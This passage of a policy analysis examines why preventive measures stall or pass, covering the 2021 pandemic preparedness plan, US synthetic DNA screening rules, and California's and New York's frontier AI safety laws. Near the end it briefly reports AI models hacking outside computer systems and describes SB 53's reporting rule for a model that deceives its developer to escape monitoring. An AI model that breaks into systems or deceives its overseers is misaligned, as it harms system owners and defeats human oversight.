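People often blame fatigue for stalled proposals, and concern about disasters does fade. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second survey asked for one priority instead of two, which exaggerates the drop, but concern probably still fell a good deal. Gilens and his colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 and found that support for more prevention spending had fallen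 by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. Most respondents still put prevention ahead of relief.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the first failure. When the White House published its plan in September 2021, COVID-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day, and attention was high but focused on the current emergency. DeLeo and colleagues examined 11 federal laws on COVID-19 from March to August 2020. All of them dealt with the pandemic's effects, and none tried to prevent another. Congress passed the first, worth $8.3 billion, within two days of its introduction. Asha George, the biodefense commission's director, later told Axios that the country had become "exceedingly good at responding to all kinds of things."

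Cost alone doesn't explain much either. Congress had already approved more than $4 trillion for the pandemic and its economic effects. The plan would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year if spread over seven to ten years, and the 2005 request was for $7.1 billion. But much of the earlier spending went to households and businesses that needed it immediately, whereas nobody would have noticed a missing research program right away.

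The choice of bill probably mattered more. Congress put the earlier money into must-pass bills. The first flu money went into a defense spending act that also paid for hurricane relief, and the BioShield money went into the annual homeland security funding act. The Biden administration wanted its $15 billion in a large package of social and climate spending, which Democrats hoped to pass without Republican votes. As they cut the package from $3.5 trillion to about half that, pandemic preparedness had to compete with child care, health coverage and clean energy. The House passed a version with only a few billion dollars for preparedness. The package collapsed in the Senate that December, and the smaller law that replaced it in 2022 left preparedness out.

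Partisanship helps explain why Democrats used that bill. In an evenly divided Senate, they could pass a budget package on their own but needed Republican votes for almost anything else. Voters were less divided than politicians, at least on the question of past spending. In the 2021 survey, most Republicans and Trump voters thought the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19.

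Party loyalty can also weaken the electoral penalty for neglecting prevention. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) found that in presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, the president's party did worse than expected in disaster-hit counties only where the other party was already dominant. A disaster made no difference where the president's own party was strong.

A different bill might not have saved the whole plan. In March 2022 House leaders dropped $15.6 billion for the ongoing COVID-19 response from a must-pass spending bill, after members objected to taking the money from aid promised to states. That December Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law as part of another must-pass bill. The law created a White House preparedness office, but Congress still didn't provide the tens of billions of dollars the administration wanted. By then pandemic fatigue and the plan's price were more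 plausible obstacles than the choice of bill, and Republican votes were necessary.

The best explanation is probably that the 2021 plan first went into the wrong bill, and by the time a better bill came along, Congress was no longer willing to spend so much. This is a judgment about a single case, but it fits the two earlier successes, where the requests were smaller and Congress paid for them through bills it had to pass anyway.

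### What attention can and cannot do

Attention can speed up a measure already taking shape, as the 2021 storm may have done for the first cold-weather standards. It can also bring in money before a disaster, as the bird flu scare did. But it doesn't ensure that the government picks a good measure. After the September 11 attacks, the government created BioWatch, a network of devices that test city air for dangerous germs. Two decades later, the biodefense commission called the technology "ineffectual" and asked Congress to replace it.

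Public attention after a disaster does not keep a long project going. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began strengthening the city's levees and expected to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

Officials may be able to make prevention visible before a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 percentage points better from 1996 to 2000 in those communities than elsewhere, relative to their earlier results. They caution that other differences between the communities could explain this. The next administration canceled the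 program in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the program with limiting the damage.

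## Industry support: screening synthetic DNA orders

No federal law requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, 20 years after federal advisers first recommended mandatory standards. The closest thing is a White House policy of November 2026, which covers only buyers who receive federal research money. Screening is cheap, the largest suppliers already do it, and many of them have asked Congress to require it of everyone. The lack of a law despite this support and so little opposition suggests that industry support is not what matters most.

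### Opposition, acquiescence, support and sponsorship

Companies can take four positions on a proposed rule. They can oppose it by trying to stop or weaken it. They can acquiesce, which means neither fighting nor promoting the rule, and adapting if it passes. They can support it by endorsing it in public, for example by signing a letter or testifying. Or they can sponsor it by spending money and staff time to get it written and passed. Sponsorship helps a bill much more than support does, because signing a letter takes a company almost no money or effort.

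The DNA industry has taken all four positions. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for clear and sensible regulation. In January 2010 a later consortium said that draft federal guidance largely matched its own rules and that it would test the parts that didn't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the biotechnology companies Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills in Congress.

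In 2021, a Maryland bill would have required DNA suppliers to get certified or face fines of up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed it, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation rather than "a patchwork of state laws". The sponsors withdrew the bill within two months. An industry can therefore support a rule in principle and still help defeat the version closest to passing.

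### Why suppliers want a rule

Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Software, some of it free, does most of the comparing, but a trained person has to review the doubtful matches. Suppliers told the health department in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs, because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of expert review did not.

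A company that already screens DNA orders stands to gain from a rule that makes its rivals screen too. Suppose $2 of the price of a $100 order pays for screening. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge $98 and make the same profit, so the supplier that does screen loses customers. Requiring every supplier to screen removes that price advantage. Some companies therefore have a reason to support a screening rule, even though it looks like what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, where the costs fall on a few companies and everyone benefits.

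Suppliers also want to know how much screening is enough. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed suppliers and their customers for *Competitive Compliance*, and nearly all the interviewees named this uncertainty as the biggest burden of screening. Suppliers didn't know whether they were spending more on it than their competitors, and scientists couldn't predict which orders a supplier would question.

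Companies also supported screening because they feared a worse law. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. It defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. According to Epstein and his co-authors, the companies that organized in 2006 wanted good rules in place before anything bad happened.

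### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. Four years later a reporter for The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was too short to be dangerous, but the story embarrassed the industry and led to calls for regulation.

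In December 2006 the federal government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended mandatory screening standards and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. A group of federal agencies considered the matter from 2007 and chose voluntary guidance instead. Guidance was easier to update than a law and required no new regulatory staff.

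While the agencies worked, the companies argued over how thorough screening should be. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed checking orders automatically against a list of worrying sequences, without human review. This would have been faster and cheaper than the method other companies were adopting, but less comprehensive. Critics attacked the plan, and the two companies dropped it within months. That November they joined three others to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol required members to have an expert review any order that might involve a pathogen or toxin, and to keep records for eight years.

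The health department's guidance, issued in October 2010, asked suppliers to verify customers and to check orders for double-stranded DNA against lists of pathogens and toxins that the government already regulated. It was voluntary, even for laboratories with federal grants. Some people in the industry considered it weaker than the standards companies had already set for themselves.

The J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organization, found in a 2015 study that most suppliers complied anyway. It said that requiring federal grantees and contractors to buy from compliant suppliers would give companies a strong incentive to follow the guidance, since these buyers made up much of the American market. The government began reviewing the guidance in 2018, let the review lapse, and restarted it in 2020. The revised guidance came out in October 2023 and covered RNA, single-stranded DNA and the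 makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's laboratory.

President Biden finally introduced a purchasing condition through an executive order on AI, which he signed the same month. The White House science office published the resulting framework in April 2024 and revised it in September. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. But President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On May 5, nine days after the planned start, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

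The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. Such research makes up about 25 percent of US work on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025, and the White House published the new policy 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

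The policy puts the requirement on the buyer. According to the CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a university laboratory with a federal life sciences grant will have to order genes from a supplier on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers" once the policy is in full effect. The health department will maintain the list with the Department of Agriculture.

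The supplier verifies the customer's identity. If the order is at least 50 nucleotides long, the supplier must also submit it to a screener, which may be an outside organization. Nucleotides are the units that make up DNA and RNA. The 2010 guidance was designed to catch dangerous stretches of 200 nucleotides or more. The 2024 framework also started at 200 but would have lowered the threshold to 50 in October 2026. A lower threshold covers more orders but tends to produce more false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

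The screener must be verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. This is the biggest change from 2024, when suppliers only had to vouch for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and run its own tests of screeners and suppliers. A screener that flags an order must report it to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must report any concern it can't resolve and keep its records for at least eight years.

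Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The government can also treat a violation as fraud under the False Claims Act. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

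The government will phase in these duties over 340 days. All of them will apply by October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended a purchasing condition.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it gives them no way to do this. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and these are the competitors that the careful companies most wanted the rule to cover.

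NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", so they could become another unfunded mandate. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but said that NIST had a lot to do quickly without assured funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a report in Science. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital readiness, because those would also help against a natural pandemic.

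### Two bills and an open letter

Only Congress can require every supplier in the American market to screen orders. On January 29, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States.

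| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders covered | Those from federally funded researchers | Those from federally funded researchers | All sales to people in the United States |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides, later 50 | 50 nucleotides | Not stated |
| Check on compliance | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST verifies screeners and runs tests | Audits and tests at random intervals |
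| Penalty | Tied to federal funding | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company |
| Timetable | First stage April 2025, second October 2026 | Full effect by October 2027 | Rules within a year of enactment |
| Who can undo it | The president | The president | Congress |

Suppliers would probably welcome several features of the bill. Universities and other established customers could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. A supplier that failed an audit would get a grace period to fix the problem, and Commerce would have to help any supplier that asked about an ambiguous order.

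In a letter on June 3, 2026, scientists, executives and former officials called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized the letter. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

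The letter warned that AI might seriously erode the knowledge barriers that have kept would-be attackers from getting biological weapons. It acknowledged that the evidence on current danger was "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The AI executives endorsed a rule that would bind another industry, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond to rules for their own products. The DNA makers' signatures are stronger evidence of industry support, because their companies would have to comply.

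The letter asked Congress to act that session. Members introduced a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, on August 31, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). The Senate had sent S. 3741 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both bills were still pending on November 12, and they will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which supports a mandate, wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result in the next Congress, early in 2027.

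### California's two laws

California's AB 1963, which became law in August 2022, requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favors suppliers with safeguards. It only requests that the University of California do the same, and the university issued its guidance in April 2023. The law puts no duty on suppliers.

AB 1864 goes much further. Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced it on February 11, 2026, and it passed its first two committees 16–0 and 12–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, less than eight months later (GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026)). The version that Senate committees considered in June barred suppliers and machine makers from producing or selling in the state unless they followed the federal framework. The penalty is a civil fine of up to $1,000,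 according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). That fine is small for a large company, which would be hurt more by losing access to California's biotechnology laboratories.

A bill that refers to a specific version of a federal standard can quickly go out of date. As introduced, the bill let companies follow either the federal framework or regulations from the state health department. The May 18 amendment made the September 2024 framework the "sole operative version", according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). The White House replaced that framework 36 days after the governor signed the bill. A state law tied to the old text would still cover private buyers, which the new federal policy does not, but suppliers would have to satisfy two different standards.

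### The capture objection

Critics of industry-backed rules worry about regulatory capture, in which a rule ends up serving the companies it regulates rather than the public. Large suppliers might favor screening because they can spread its cost over more orders than a start-up can. They might also press for a standard that is easy to meet, then cite it to reassure customers and legislators.

Hovde and her co-authors think the first danger is small. Four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market, but they compete fiercely, and dozens of smaller companies specialize in long or difficult sequences. Screening costs those specialists little compared with making the DNA, and free software lowers the cost of screening further. In the bulk market, economies of scale in manufacturing already keep newcomers out far more effectively than screening would. Many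 suppliers already screen because they serve federally funded customers.

This argument is reasonable, but Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for a mandate. They based their account of industry opinion on companies and scientists who had already spoken out for legislation, so they may have left out small suppliers that feared the rule. Mehta and Hopkins also favor a mandate, but they take the risk more seriously because large companies find compliance easier. They propose public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier can hire a screener instead of building its own system.

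The history gives more support to the worry about weak standards. In 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 proposed a cheaper and less thorough method, although some other companies were already doing more. The 2024 draft of the federal framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin. After comments from interested parties, the final version covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Narrowing the definition may have been a sensible way to avoid useless alarms, and not all the commenters were companies. But the change shows that much of the argument is over definitions that few outsiders follow.

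The 2026 policy and S. 3741 both guard against this by having the government test the screening. Tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, provided NIST has the staff to run them.

### Why support did not produce a federal law

Mehta and Hopkins see a policy window, citing 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. The count overstates how much the government did, because five of the 18 were bills and nine were letters, reports, strategies or announcements. The other four were three executive orders and the 2024 framework. Interest had clearly grown, but most of these actions required nothing of anyone outside the government.

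The lack of a settled regulator was probably the main cause of delay. The health department wrote the guidance of 2010 and 2023, and the White House science office wrote the 2024 framework. The 2026 policy divides the work among NIST, the health department and the Department of Agriculture, while S. 3741 would put the Commerce Department in charge. No agency has the kind of authority over DNA suppliers that FERC has over power companies, so none could order all suppliers to screen. S. 3741 attributes "slow policymaking" to the division of authority among agencies and would have the White House science office propose a way to consolidate it.

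Congress also has more trouble legislating on a divided subject, because committees may dispute who controls it. Mehta and Hopkins add that recent Congresses have passed unusually few laws of any kind. Screening bills have competed with one another. Besides S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, members have introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would direct NIST to develop technical standards (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). A legislator who wants to do something about DNA synthesis can back that bill without voting for a mandate.

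No attack using synthetic DNA has forced lawmakers to act. The Guardian story showed that harm was possible, which is enough under Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but nobody was hurt and the companies responded by organizing themselves. Their voluntary work may have made a law seem less urgent. Experts estimate that about 20 percent of orders still go unscreened, so supporters of a law have to ask for floor time to close a remaining gap that has not yet caused a disaster.

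Suppliers' support may also have been too mild to overcome these obstacles. The American market for synthetic DNA was worth about $1.6 billion in 2024, which is small for an industry trying to get the attention of congressional leaders. Without a law, a company that already screens loses some business to less careful rivals, but it can stay in business. No public record shows how much suppliers have spent lobbying for a mandate, so this explanation is a guess.

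Some of the delay had better reasons. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease, which made it hard to write a rule that went beyond lists of known pathogens. Some scientists also thought that lack of laboratory skill was a bigger barrier to misuse than lack of access to DNA. Gronvall welcomed the voluntary guidance in 2010 and argued against anything stricter, but by 2021 she was testifying in favor of Maryland's certification bill. A mandate in 2010 might have locked in poor screening methods, but that is a weaker argument against a mandate now that NIST has begun developing ways to measure how well screening tools work.

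### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement comparable to the American funding condition. The European Commission proposed a stricter rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The rule would apply to every business that sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union, whoever the customer is, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. National governments would enforce it, so its effect could vary by country.

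These rules also matter abroad because suppliers sell internationally. American buyers account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and a foreign supplier that wants their business would have to meet an American mandate. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium, although China has no national guidance on screening. Many smaller suppliers have no such incentive. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

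New Zealand's government put a screening mandate in its Gene Technology Bill, which also deals with genetically modified organisms. The bill stalled in early 2026 because the governing coalition could not agree on the provisions about modified organisms. Like the American pandemic plan of 2021, the mandate depended on a larger bill that politicians disputed for other reasons.

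## State AI safety laws

In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York passed three bills requiring developers of frontier AI models to guard against catastrophes, which no federal law required at the time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace most of its text. The bills dealt with the same danger and many of the same companies within 16 months, so they are more similar to each other than solar storms and nuclear pulses are.

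Legislatures passed SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act by wide margins. The outcomes differed because of what the governors would accept. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives SB 1047's final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29–8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). The RAISE Act passed 58–1 and 119–22 in its original, strict form (Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*).

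### What the bills required

The table compares four texts, including two versions of New York's law because it changed so much after it passed. The California texts are the Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which is SB 1047, and the signed version of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The New York texts are the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the replacement text in its *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). All four use training with more than 10^26 total arithmetic operations as the starting point for which models they cover.

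| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those whose model cost over $100 million in computing | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Before training | Published, and binding on the company | Before release | Same as SB 53, but "in detail" |
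| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who manage safety risks | No | No |
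| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if a violation did harm or threatened public safety | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for damages | Yes, in suits by the attorney general | No | No | No |
| Public bodies | Attorney general, and a new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general, with reports to the emergency services office | Attorney general, with reports also to the state homeland security division | Attorney general, and a new office in the financial regulator |

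SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Companies that rent out computing power had to identify any customer buying enough to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to cut that customer off.

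SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do. A large developer must publish a plan covering ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous abilities, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects a model from theft. The law sets no standard for what the plan should contain on each topic, but a company that breaks its own plan can be fined. A large developer must also publish a report with each new model and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer with $200 million in revenue wouldn't count as large, so it could train an equally powerful model and avoid most of these requirements. Its public report would need only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

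Legislators weakened SB 53 in its last weeks in the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they addressed opponents' concerns by removing independent audits due to start in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will send the legislature suggestions each year.

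The maximum fine fell from SB 1047 to SB 53. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

New York's amended law copies most of SB 53 but gives the state a stronger regulator, a new office that can write rules and ask for further reports. Large developers must register with the office and share its running costs, so it won't depend entirely on the legislature for money. FERC is funded in a similar way. SB 53 includes no appropriation, and its plan for a public computing cluster for researchers takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

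### The veto and the working group

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

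SB 53 keeps the flaw that Newsom emphasized in SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold and exempts developers with less revenue from most duties, so it focuses even more on big companies. His objection to strict standards is a better guide to what he later signed. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he thought SB 1047's requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies, and he opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50.

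After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. In a June 2025 report, the experts recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and test results and that developers report serious incidents, with reporting voluntary for users. They also favored independent evaluation and wider protection for whistleblowers. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had known more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

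Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report within weeks, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law follows the experts' advice on disclosure and incident reports. But it includes a threshold based on company size, which the experts had cautioned against because a small company can build a risky model. Legislators also removed independent audits, which would have fitted the report's advice. The experts shaped the kind of law California passed, but bargaining with opponents settled many of its terms.

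### Supporters and opponents

Wiener presented SB 1047 as a "commonsense measure" that turned promises by large AI companies into law (ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that regulating frontier models was a job for Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

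A year later Anthropic formally supported SB 53. It told the legislature that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalize what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. It argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures. DNA suppliers that screen their orders make much the same argument about competition from suppliers that don't.

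The Assembly committee listed more than 50 supporters of the bill, including labor unions, children's groups and AI safety organizations. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Nine business groups opposed the bill outright or unless legislators amended it. Three of them, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, that the reports might expose trade secrets, and that companies should get 60 days to correct a violation. They also said the law should cover risky models from small companies. Newsom's veto and the working group had made a similar point, but it is at odds with the groups' other complaints because it would have brought more companies under rules they considered too heavy.

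The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, said it set a minimum standard for the largest developers and passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). After the industry lobbied, Governor Kathy Hochul sought to scale the bill back (Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025)). In her signing memo, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Her complaint was fair because the bill banned releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm but gave no test for what was unreasonable. The legislature could have defined the term, but the amended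 law removed the ban instead.

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then passes them as a "chapter amendment" the following year (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Hochul's first proposal for the RAISE Act was almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025), and legislators won back a few stronger terms. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

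### Why the outcomes differed

The simplest explanation is that the governors would accept duties to disclose but not duties that could stop a release or cost a company tens of millions of dollars. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both banned unreasonably risky releases and allowed penalties that could reach $10 million or more. The two enacted laws include neither provision. Fast reporting does not seem to have been an obstacle, because New York kept its 72-hour deadline.

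The RAISE Act is the best evidence for this explanation, because the governor and the legislature stayed the same while the terms changed. But Hochul could ask for the text of California's SB 53 only because California had already passed it. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act or signed something closer to the original.

Newsom may also have signed because he had chosen the experts himself, and vetoing a bill based on their report would have been awkward. The report also let him sign a bill on frontier AI without appearing to reverse himself. New York's law can't be used to test this explanation, since Hochul modeled it on California's.

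Company support is harder to assess. Anthropic's view became more favorable, and the three business groups thanked legislators for recent improvements. But companies probably objected less partly because the bill required less of them. SB 1047 also failed despite Anthropic's cautious approval.

The lack of a federal law can't by itself explain the difference, because there was none in 2024 either. Newsom did cite that gap when he signed SB 53, which he called a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The outlook in Washington had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to safety guidance that a federal institute was preparing, but President Trump had since revoked Biden's AI order. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, some members of Congress wanted to override state AI laws.

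Three bills are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the cost to companies, the duties, the governor's involvement, Anthropic's position and the federal outlook all changed within a year between SB 1047 and SB 53. New York adds little independent evidence because it copied California. A better test would be a strict bill that came from a governor's own experts, or a light one that every large AI company opposed. For now, the lighter duties are the most likely explanation, mainly because of Hochul's changes to the New York bill.

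### Two readings of SB 53

Critics can fairly say that SB 53 mostly writes into law what leading companies were already doing. According to the law's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety plans, and Anthropic said the same in its letter of support. A company can also rewrite its plan. If a developer has promised not to release any model that passes a test of biological weapons knowledge, it could raise the passing mark, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and release a model that would have passed under the old mark without breaking its promise.

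The protections for employees are narrow too. They cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who happened to notice a danger would have to rely on older, more general laws. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. Winshell's earlier article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), attributes the weakening of the law as a whole to lobbying by technology companies.

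Supporters see the law as something to build on. It turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, so a company can no longer quietly ignore its own plan. It bars developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks, and it gives the state information about models that the public hasn't seen. The technology department's yearly suggestions give legislators a regular occasion to update the law. The legislature also states in its findings that smaller developers may need regulating later.

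Other states have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as states with laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. But starting small has a risk, because a modest law can become the most that other states are willing to adopt, at least for a while. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill by a wide margin when Governor Hochul used SB 53 to weaken it.

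### The laws in 2026

SB 53's first serious test showed a gap in its definition of an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that AI models had hacked into outside computer systems by September 2026, and that the law did not cover the case involving OpenAI. Wiener told Pho that leaving such cases out had been a mistake.

SB 53's wording leaves a gap in what developers must report. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network and does $10 million in damage, but nobody gets hurt. The developer wouldn't have to report it, because a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm generally counts only above $1 billion or 50 serious casualties. The one exception is if the model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047's broader test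 would have required a report within 72 hours if the model had acted without a user's request and the incident clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. New York's original bill had a similar rule, but the amended version uses California's definition and so will have the same gap when it takes effect.

Legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53's reporting requirement so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting minor events, but the state may not learn of near misses that would warn it of something worse.

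On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Two months later his office published next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what happens to the plans and the next steps.

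It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made companies more careful. The first official summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, treats important choices about the law as still open a year after it passed. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, is a co-author.

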